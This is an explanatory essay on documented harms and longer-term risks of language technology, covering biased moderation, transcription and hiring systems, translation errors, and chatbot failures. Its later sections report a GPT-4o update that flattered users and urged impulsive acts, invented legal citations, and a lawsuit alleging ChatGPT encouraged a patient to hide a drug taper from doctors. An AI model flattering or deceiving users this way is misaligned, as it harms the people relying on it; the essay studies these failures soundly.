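# Present harms and longer-term risks of language technology, and how NLP research has responded to each

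## Language technology and the community that studies it

Natural language processing (NLP) is the research field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. Most people encounter it in everyday products. Translators turn a Portuguese menu into English, speech transcribers caption videos or type up a doctor's dictation, moderation filters flag abusive posts on social networks, and chatbots answer questions, draft letters and, increasingly, carry out tasks. The same techniques are used less visibly in résumé screening, call centres and search engines. Researchers have tried them in many other areas, and *NLP for Social Good* (Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, 2025) surveys uses that include detecting depression, giving students feedback and spotting human rights violations in Telegram posts.

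### From text to a decision about a person

Most of these products now rely on a language model, a system that engineers train to predict text and can then use to classify, translate, answer questions or converse. The model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts. A program takes a passage of text, hides the next word, and has the model assign a probability to every word that might come next. It then adjusts the numbers so that the actual next word would have received a slightly higher probability. Over billions of these steps, the model learns grammar and many facts.

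A system trained on text also picks up whatever associations the text contains. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in NLP, cites a well-known example. In numerical representations of words learned from text, names common among African Americans were closer to unpleasant words than names common among European Americans were.

To use a word-predicting model to take down abusive posts, a company first pays people to label thousands of example posts as offensive or acceptable. Further training then adjusts the model until its output, now a single number between 0 and 1, matches those judgements as closely as possible. The labels reflect the annotators' habits. In one experiment that Blodgett and colleagues describe, annotators who had first been told about possible dialect differences were significantly less likely to mark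 tweets with features of African-American English as offensive.

To turn the score into a decision, the company picks a cut-off, say 0.8, above which it removes a post or sends it to a human moderator. A lower cut-off catches more abuse but also more harmless posts. Suppose that posts in one dialect score 0.15 higher than equivalent posts in another. A joke that scores 0.7 stays up, while the same joke in the other dialect scores 0.85 and comes down, even though nobody at the company chose to treat the two speakers differently. These numbers are invented, but studies in the same survey found that toxicity detectors rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than tweets without them.

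Résumé screening can fail in the same way. *Societal Impact of NLP*, a set of 2023 teaching slides from the University of Washington, gives the example of an applicant who loses out because the screening system has learned to associate typically "masculine" hobbies with getting hired.

Translation systems, transcribers and chatbots produce text that a person then acts on. The University of Washington slides cite a case, reported by the *Guardian* in October 2017, in which a machine translation error led police to arrest the person whose words were mistranslated, who was not the one using the translator. It also matters whether people can opt out. Someone can close a captioning app if it fails on their accent, but a job applicant whose first interviewer is a virtual agent doesn't have that choice. How far to trust the text is a separate problem, and a serious one in medicine, where Karamolegkou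 and colleagues see growing evidence that large language models lack the stability and grasp of context needed for autonomous clinical decisions.

### Present harms

A present harm is one that a system in use causes today. The harm is documented if a measurement, an official finding or the company's own admission supports it. A claim in a lawsuit or a news story is an allegation unless it has such support.

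Much of the research on harm to social groups distinguishes allocational from representational harms, terms that Blodgett and colleagues adopted from earlier work. An allocational harm is the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. A representational harm is the depiction of a group in a way that demeans or erases it, for instance in search results that repeat a stereotype. The lopsided moderation filter causes both, because it denies some people the chance to speak in public and labels their ordinary way of talking as an insult.

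The terms are less clear in practice. Blodgett and colleagues classify differences in performance as representational harm, although a transcription system that makes more errors for speakers of one dialect does not obviously depict anyone. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) treats these differences separately, under "capability fairness", which a language model has when its performance is equal across groups or differs for a justifiable reason. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) still found that definitions of representational harm were often under-specified. They propose separating what a system does with words from the effect this has on people.

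How researchers define harm matters because they can only measure what they have defined, and they have tended to measure what is easy. Of the 146 papers in Blodgett and colleagues' survey, 30 gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* offers the practical explanation that performance tests are easier to build than studies of who lost a job or a loan, and that test designers hope the results predict such losses. A model can therefore do well on a bias test without anyone knowing whether people's prospects have improved.

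### Longer-term risks, and where the line falls

Longer-term risks are large effects that people expect mainly from more capable or more widely used systems. They range from mass job loss to loss of human control, meaning systems that pursue aims their operators did not intend and cannot correct. Discussions of these risks often focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, although there is no agreed definition. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) was an early and direct treatment of longer-term risks within NLP. Bowman uses "underclaiming" to mean making research claims that understate what current systems can do. He objected to it partly because it leaves people unprepared. He expected better systems to amplify both the harms and the benefits of language technology.

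The harms and risks of language technology do not divide neatly into present and future, as persuasion shows.

A small present harm from language technology could become a large risk, even within a single year, if the system reaches more people or becomes more capable. For example, a campaign worker might ask a chatbot for a misleading message about an opponent and send it to one voter, which does a small harm. If the same chatbot wrote a different message for each of ten million voters, using whatever the campaign knows about them, it might swing an election. The risk would be larger still with a model that argued better than any human canvasser. Bowman worries that highly capable AI could make persuasion campaigns so effective that the company or government behind them becomes almost unaccountable.

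In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four things: how advanced the systems are, how soon their effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. For example, a system of modest ability may have very long-lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could deepen inequality irreversibly. They also think the two-way split has led researchers to neglect issues that fall in between.

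The distinction between present harms and longer-term risks is clearer at the extremes. An arrest after a mistranslation can happen with existing technology, whereas a large-scale loss of human control would require systems that can act effectively on their own. For cases in between, the choice of label depends partly on a judgement about how much an existing problem will grow.

### How the field works

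The main professional body in NLP is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It runs an annual meeting, also called ACL, as well as regional conferences for North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific, a large conference on empirical methods (EMNLP) and two journals. Their papers go into the ACL Anthology, a public archive that also includes related conferences and now holds about 140,000 papers. Few disciplines keep so much of their output in one place, so it is possible to count what NLP researchers have and have not written about. Such counts miss a good deal of work that companies publish on their own websites, and much research on language models that goes to general machine-learning conferences.

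Conferences select papers through peer review, in which other researchers judge them. According to ACL's *Main Conference* page, authors first submit a paper to a shared service, ACL Rolling Review, where reviewers assess it and a more senior area chair summarizes the reviews. The authors can then commit the paper and its reviews to a conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept it.

ACL (2026), which met in San Diego in July, received 12,148 submissions. It accepted 2,296, or 18.9%, for the main conference and another 2,163 for Findings, a second tier of publication. The January review round alone took 8,594 reviewers. The chairs also thanked 171 ethics reviewers, who work under rules that the field adopted only recently. The chairs had to reject more than 100 already accepted papers for citing literature that does not exist.

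University and company researchers run these events together. In 2026, the general chair came from Johns Hopkins University, while one ethics chair worked for Meta and the other for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Authorship is mixed too, though estimates of the mix depend on what counts as a company. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted any for-profit firm. Of 58,687 papers from ACL venues, 27.65% had at least one company author, but only 2.68% had company authors alone. The yearly share with at least one company author stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022, and was still above a third in 2024.

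Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, got much lower figures, 5% in 2017 and 14% in 2022, because they looked only for the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange, which leaves out private firms such as OpenAI. At the high end, *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) reports a share of 44% for EMNLP 2022. The sample was only 100 papers, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, and EMNLP attracts more company authors than any other venue in Bosten and Kleinberg's data. Still, the two counts that follow the whole literature over time both show a steep rise after 2017.

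Bylines also understate the connection, since companies pay for much university research. Abdalla and colleagues checked the CVs of people who published at ACL in 2022. Among faculty with information online, 66% had received company funding, and 74% of the students had held a company scholarship or internship. As Bosten and Kleinberg acknowledge, none of this proves that an employer or a funder shaped a particular result. They also pointed out in early 2025 that ACL, unlike many journals, did not require authors to declare such interests.

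### AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers outside NLP also study how language technology affects society. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), two broader research traditions took shape from the mid-2010s as AI systems came into practical use.

AI ethics research centres on fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems in use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. They note that its researchers tend to look for the cause of a failure in historical inequities as well as in the code. The field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, date from 2018.

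AI safety research aims to make AI systems, especially more capable ones, reliable and controllable. Roytburg and Miller trace its history from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that a machine far more intelligent than people might threaten human survival, to engineering problems such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its work appears in preprints and blog posts.

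The AI ethics and AI safety communities seldom write papers together, though their interests overlap. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that ethics papers focus on injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers focus on anticipating what more capable systems might do. Both communities are concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

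NLP products cause many of the harms that AI ethics documents. Bowman observed that by 2021, researchers concerned with long-term AI risk had turned much of their attention to language models but had little contact with the people in NLP who worked on them. Has the field been slow to respond to documented harms, or to the risks that may follow? Its ethics developed around systems already in use. Should it also cover what more capable systems might do?

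## Harms from systems that classify, translate and transcribe

Moderation filters, résumé screeners, and translation and transcription systems were in wide use before chatbots, so researchers have had longer to study how they fail. Some failures come from biased labels, like those behind the moderation filter described earlier. Others come from a shortage of examples, because a system trained on plenty of one group's language and little of another's makes more mistakes on the second group.

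The harm an error causes depends largely on what a company or public body does with the output. A wrong score does no harm if nobody acts on it, but an applicant can miss out on a job if an employer uses the score to reject people automatically.

### A worked example

Suppose a social network runs a filter over a million posts, 900,000 in dialect A and 100,000 in dialect B. All the numbers are invented. In both dialects, 2% of the posts are abusive, and the filter removes 80% of those. It also removes 1% of the harmless posts in dialect A and 5% of those in dialect B.

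| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 882,000 | 98,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 8,820 | 4,900 |
| Abusive posts removed | 14,400 | 1,600 |
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 38% | 75% |

Speakers of dialect B write a tenth of all posts but more than a third of those wrongly removed. Three in four of their removed posts are harmless. The company could easily overlook this because the filter classifies 98.2% of all posts correctly.

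The company could raise the cut-off for dialect B until the filter removes only 1% of harmless posts in that dialect. Wrongful removals would fall from 4,900 to 980. But if the filter then caught half of the abusive posts instead of 80%, another 600 abusive posts would stay up, and many of them might be aimed at speakers of dialect B. Human moderators could avoid this trade-off by checking each post before it is removed, if they understood the dialect.

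### Bias in a test and harm in use

A typical laboratory test gives a system two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the dialect of a post or the name on a résumé, and compares the outputs. Because the researcher controls the difference, a good test can show that the system responds to it. The test can't show whether any company uses the system to moderate posts or screen résumés, what cut-off the company sets, or how often a moderator or recruiter corrects the system's mistakes.

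Evidence from real-world use includes records of decisions, interviews with users, court rulings and company admissions. It can show that people were harmed, but the cause is often hard to establish. Rejected job applicants rarely learn whether software or a recruiter turned them down, and the employer's data may not record their race or age. Laboratory results are much more plentiful, partly because researchers can test a public model without a company's cooperation.

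### Hate-speech filters and African American English

The best-known test of unequal moderation is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained a classifier on each of two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic language. They used a separate program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words, and examined the classifiers' mistakes.

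The classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what the researchers call white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the larger collection wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% respectively as abusive. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), because annotators had marked most of the African American English tweets as offensive and its labels usually matched theirs.

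These rates do not apply to Twitter as a whole, because the smaller collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, not from a sample of everyday conversation. Inferring dialect from written words is also difficult, and *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls the practice contested. Sap and colleagues partly answered that objection with 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. Tweets by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled "offensive". Treating this gap as bias still assumes, as the researchers acknowledged, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one group than in the other.

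Part of the bias came from the labels. In the annotation experiment mentioned earlier, workers said that 42.5% of tweets in African American English could offend someone. The share was 33.1% among workers who were told the likely dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

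Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also found the same kind of bias in all five datasets they tested. To reduce this bias, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect abuse while discouraging it from relying on features of African American English. This substantially reduced false alarms on text in that dialect, with little loss of accuracy.

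Widely available tools still had the problem after better methods were developed. Sap and colleagues had shown that Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective and several open tools on YouTube comments, tweets and transcribed interviews, and found bias in most of them.

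Together, these studies are strong evidence that many classifiers penalise African American English. None of them counted the posts a platform removed, so they don't show how many people such filters have silenced.

### Speech recognition

Researchers usually measure transcription by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

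Those systems are now obsolete, but later work has found similar gaps. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) used conversations between nurses and home-care patients. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. Both rates seem too high for transcripts to go into medical records unchecked.

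*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, June 2026) compares six commercial services on the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Every service's error rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for them than for a control group. Among people with aphasia, error rates were about 12% for the mildest type in the data and 31% for the most severe. Error rates were also higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, even after the researchers accounted for background noise, pauses and several other factors. The transcripts date from October 2023, and Google has since released two newer versions of the model the paper tested.

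Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied African Americans' experiences of speech recognition and found that its failures made them feel "othered", or treated as outsiders. This is direct evidence of emotional harm from using these systems, but not of harms such as a lost job or a wrong diagnosis.

People for whom these tools work badly may still depend on them. Aphasia often makes typing difficult, and five of the seven people with aphasia whom Mei and colleagues surveyed said that speech recognition worked "moderately well" for them. The healthcare review found that speech recognition had improved workflow in neurosurgery and radiology, though it handled specialist terms, noise and conversations among several people poorly.

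### Invented passages in transcripts

Speech recognition systems can add fluent sentences that nobody said, and word error rates are less useful for transcripts with such errors. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) investigated these inventions in OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022. In the spring of 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short clips from interviews with people with aphasia and a control group through Whisper twice. A program picked out transcripts that changed between runs and contained more words than the speaker had said. The researchers read these transcripts and confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This method would have missed any invention that came out the same both times, so the true rate may have been higher.

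The speech recognition system Whisper sometimes invents text that nobody said. In one clip, a speaker describes a boy about to take an umbrella, and Whisper adds that "he killed a number of people". Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the inventions harmful because they described violence, made up facts such as a person's illness, or imitated an authority such as a newsreader. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Long pauses seem to explain much of this gap. Whisper generates each piece of text partly from what it has already written, so it can continue with a plausible sentence when there is nothing to transcribe.

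When the researchers ran the 187 problem clips again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. They did not rerun the other clips, so they could not calculate a new overall rate.

Later experiments concentrate on audio that contains no speech, where any text is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański and colleagues (2025) got text from Whisper's large-v3 version on 40.3% of such inputs. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 86.88% for the same version on a different set of clips. The two results show how much the rate depends on which noises researchers choose, and neither measures how often Whisper invents text in an ordinary meeting.

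Aparin and colleagues reduced their figure to 27.33% by adjusting Whisper's internal activity as it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other speech systems also produced text for 25.2% to 35.5% of noise recordings, while the paper's own model did so for 4.5%. Whisper's errors may also spread to other systems, because developers have trained some of them on its transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

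The risk to patients is plausible. Koenecke (2025), in a summary of *Careless Whisper*, links to an Associated Press report about a transcription tool used in hospitals inventing text. But the original study used clips from a research archive, so it cannot show whether an invented sentence has ever changed someone's treatment.

### Prejudice about how people write

A language model can pick up prejudice about a dialect even when it avoids openly racist statements. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of texts in African American English and standard American English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models convicted these writers in 68.7% of cases, compared with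 62.1% for writers of standard English.

The models gave these verdicts in an experiment, and no court had asked for them. The experiment showed a hidden association that could matter if someone used a model to assess essays, witness statements or job applications. The same models often described African Americans positively when the researchers asked about them directly, so a test that only asks about race openly would have missed the prejudice.

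The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested, including GPT-4, are now old, but related work has found prejudice in newer models and another language. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui and colleagues (2025) found that models linked dialect speakers with negative traits and made biased decisions about them. Explicitly naming someone as a dialect speaker produced more bias than writing in the dialect did, so the form of prejudice varies.

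### Résumé screening

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a standard example of bias learned from training data. Reuters reported in October 2018 that engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon disbanded the team and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case therefore shows that a company found a flaw in its own system, but not that any woman was denied a job because of it.

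Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, put different names on otherwise identical résumés and had three open models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a bias in the opposite direction. When they gave newer chat models realistic details about an employer, the models recommended Black and female candidates for interviews more often than white and male ones, by up to 12 percentage points. Together, the studies show that the bias found in one screening system does not reliably predict the bias in another. Because they used different models and tasks, they do not show that bias changed direction over time.

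Companies often reply that a person makes the final decision, but this is a weak protection if the recruiter mostly accepts the system's ranking. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people, who chose candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates without biased recommendations, but when the recommendations favoured one race, they followed them up to 90% of the time.

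The main legal test is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023, saying that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software without success. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be acting as an agent of the employers, as Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* recounts. The applicants rely on disparate impact, so they need not prove that anyone intended to discriminate. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, explains that they must show that the tools produced significantly worse outcomes for protected groups.

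Their claims remain allegations. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring their other claims as a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

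Workday denies discrimination and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. In its filings, the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It says that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and lack of replies from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on any of these points. If Workday is right about the data, even a large lawsuit with access to company records may not settle whether the software disadvantaged older applicants in practice.

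### Translation in court and in hospital

Harms from mistranslation, such as the arrest mentioned earlier, are among the clearest from systems in use because a court or police force may later state what went wrong. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The Spanish wording could mean "Can I find the car?" A federal judge ruled that the driver had not validly consented and excluded the evidence. The ruling covers one encounter and does not show how often police searches go wrong in this way.

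Medical studies have measured how often machine translation makes errors, but not what happened to the patients. Khoong and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had bilingual readers check 647 sentences from doctors' discharge instructions. Google Translate translated 92% of them correctly into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. The researchers judged that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause clinically significant harm. Taira and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, found that translations kept the meaning in 94% of cases in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian.

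These studies predate current language models, so their rates do not describe the latest translators. They also show a benefit, because a Spanish speaker who would otherwise go home with instructions in English gets a mostly accurate translation. A hospital could keep much of that benefit by having an interpreter check the instructions that could hurt someone if mistranslated, such as drug doses.

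### Languages with little training data

Many languages are served worse than Armenian. Most of the world's more than 7,000 languages have little of the text and few of the labelled examples that developers need. A moderation filter may then miss abuse because its training data contained few examples of it, or delete harmless posts because it detects a word without accounting for how the word is used.

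*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) measured both problems in five open moderation systems, from a keyword list to two recent models, using public test cases in eleven languages. The cases include hateful and harmless sentences that share a slur or swear word, so a system has to distinguish an attack from an expression of solidarity. The researchers measured how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers.

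In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than the native speakers. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. One system had both its highest rate of false alarms and its highest rate of missed harm in the same language. Sabadin and colleagues warn that a badly served language can look fairly treated if a company reports only false alarms, because a filter that flags almost nothing in a language raises few false alarms there but misses most of the harm.

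Two of the three researchers work for the company Tuteliq AB. They argue that moderation should recognise what a message does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, instead of how it is worded. Their experiment supports the criticism of existing systems but, as they acknowledge, does not test that alternative. They also did not test commercial services, so the results do not show how well large platforms moderate these languages today.

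The most serious evidence of harm from deployed systems comes from Myanmar. In 2018, an independent assessment that Facebook commissioned concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence there, and Facebook agreed. Sabadin and colleagues also cite a 2023 Amnesty International report alleging that Meta's algorithms amplified content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, and that its moderation failed to respond properly. Staffing and company policy mattered in both countries as well as software, so neither case shows how much violence a better classifier would have prevented.

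Poor service in a language does not by itself prove a particular social harm. In *Beyond Good Intentions* (August 2026), Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla criticised NLP papers that blur this distinction. Of the 100 papers they examined on multilingual NLP and languages with few resources, 42% commonly relied on weak support, such as anecdotes, self-citation or broad claims with little connection to the technical work. Some papers warned of exclusion from AI or the disappearance of a language without evidence about the people affected. Others presented a new dataset as a remedy without explaining how it would help. 55% of the papers stated the goal of "serving communities", and 48% that of "reducing inequality".

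The figures describe only this sample. Ousidhoum and colleagues looked for well-known papers and searched for terms such as "decolonization", which probably brought in more sweeping claims than a random selection. They also read mainly abstracts and introductions, so they may have missed qualifications later in the papers. They accept that many of these languages deserve more research, and suggest that pressure from reviewers may encourage authors to exaggerate.

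Their criticism applies to evidence of harm in any language. A low test score in Tagalog, for example, supports the claim that a filter works badly in Tagalog. To claim that Filipinos suffer more abuse as a result, a researcher would need to study what people in the Philippines see and report.

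## Harms from chatbots and text generators

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes text on whatever subject the user raises, so it can fail in ways that its developers never thought to test. Engineers can check a moderation filter, which can only get a score wrong, against posts that people have already labelled, but nobody has a list of correct answers to questions such as "Should I tell my doctor?" or "Is my brother spying on me?"

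### What open-ended generation adds

Because a language model learns to produce probable text, its mistakes read as smoothly as its correct answers. It can invent a court case with believable parties, a date and a page number. A reader who doesn't already know the subject has little reason to doubt it.

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from a later stage of training, in which developers give the model prompts, rate its replies and adjust it so that highly rated replies become more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rating combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

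The balance between accuracy and user approval affects which replies are rated higher. In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the rating, the candid reply gets the higher rating, 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply does, 0.70 to 0.60. A chatbot can therefore learn to flatter users even if no one at the company wants it to.

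Conversations with a chatbot can go on for months. Each reply depends partly on earlier messages, and some products also store facts about the user. A false belief expressed in January may therefore still affect replies in March. By May 2025, OpenAI had noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year before.

Chatbots are also cheap to run, so a campaign could afford the millions of personalised messages described earlier.

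### What different kinds of evidence can show

To show that a chatbot harmed someone, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. An experiment does this by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or an alternative and comparing the results. Much of the evidence about chatbots comes from lawsuits and company announcements, which don't include such a comparison.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
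|---|---|---|
| Court ruling or sanction | What happened in one case, after a judge has examined it | How often it happens |
| Undecided lawsuit | What the plaintiffs allege, sometimes with chat logs | Whether the allegations are true, and whether the chatbot caused the harm |
| Company usage data | Roughly how many users show some sign of trouble | Whether the product made them worse |
| Randomised experiment | Whether the system changed what participants thought or did | Whether it has the same effect in everyday life |
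| Employment records | How jobs changed for large groups of workers | Why they changed |

Chat logs make a lawsuit more informative because they record what the chatbot wrote. But even a complete log can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

### False information that people rely on

Invented legal citations are among the best-documented chatbot errors, because anyone can check whether a cited ruling exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer that it was. The fake citations wasted the time of the court and the other side, but they did not decide the case, which the judge dismissed because the claim was filed too late.

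Judges in several countries have since dealt with filings that contain invented citations, and ACL's chairs found such citations in papers they had already accepted. These cases are strong evidence that professionals rely on false output, but they don't show how common the problem is, because they include only the invented citations that someone caught. A researcher could measure how common it is in court filings by checking every citation in a random sample from before and after ChatGPT's release.

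Getting news is a more everyday use of chatbots. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers to questions about current affairs. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*. The sourcing was seriously flawed in 31%, and 20% contained invented details or outdated information.

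Google's Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, which raised the average considerably. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of its competitors. The assistants had also improved since the BBC's earlier study, from February 2025. The share of answers about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the EBU study.

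These results are now a year old, and companies have replaced the models. The journalists also worked for broadcasters with a stake in the outcome, since the EBU was pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity (EBU, 2025). Even so, the study is good evidence that the assistants often got the news wrong in 2025.

The evidence that readers came to believe anything false is much weaker, because the study rated the answers without testing what readers believed. DW, the German broadcaster, quotes the EBU's deputy director general as saying that such errors endanger public trust and could deter people from taking part in democracy, but this is a prediction. The audience was also still small. In a 2025 survey cited by DW, 7% of online news consumers used chatbots for news, as did 15% of those under 25. A better study would give some people a chatbot's answer and others the original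 article, then test what they believed a week later. It would also hide the assistants' names from the people rating the answers.

Wrong medical advice could do far more damage. In October 2026, the parents of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, they allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure drug within about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February 2026, about two days after her last dose. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy.

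The *New York Times* reviewed her chat history and found that she had expressed concern at least 158 times about stopping the drug. Her neurologist told the newspaper that he would not have considered stopping it, given her medical history. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the older model involved, GPT-4o, was no longer available. The chat logs and medical records make the alleged chain of events unusually specific, but no court has ruled on the claims, and a court would have to decide whether she would have stopped taking the drug without ChatGPT.

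### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, dangerously agreeable. By the company's own account, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days later and acknowledged that such behaviour could affect users' mental health and make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

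OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off, but it did well on automated tests, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users who tried the update in a small trial also seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of these results and later called that "the wrong call". User approval was a poor safeguard in this case, since users are likely to approve of a flattering model.

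The admission documents the behaviour but no injury to any particular user. OpenAI was unusually well placed to look for one, because its trial had given the update to only some users. It compared the two groups' ratings, preferences and patterns of use. A better study would have followed both groups for several weeks and asked about their sleep, relationships and any big decisions they had made.

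### Signs of distress among users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

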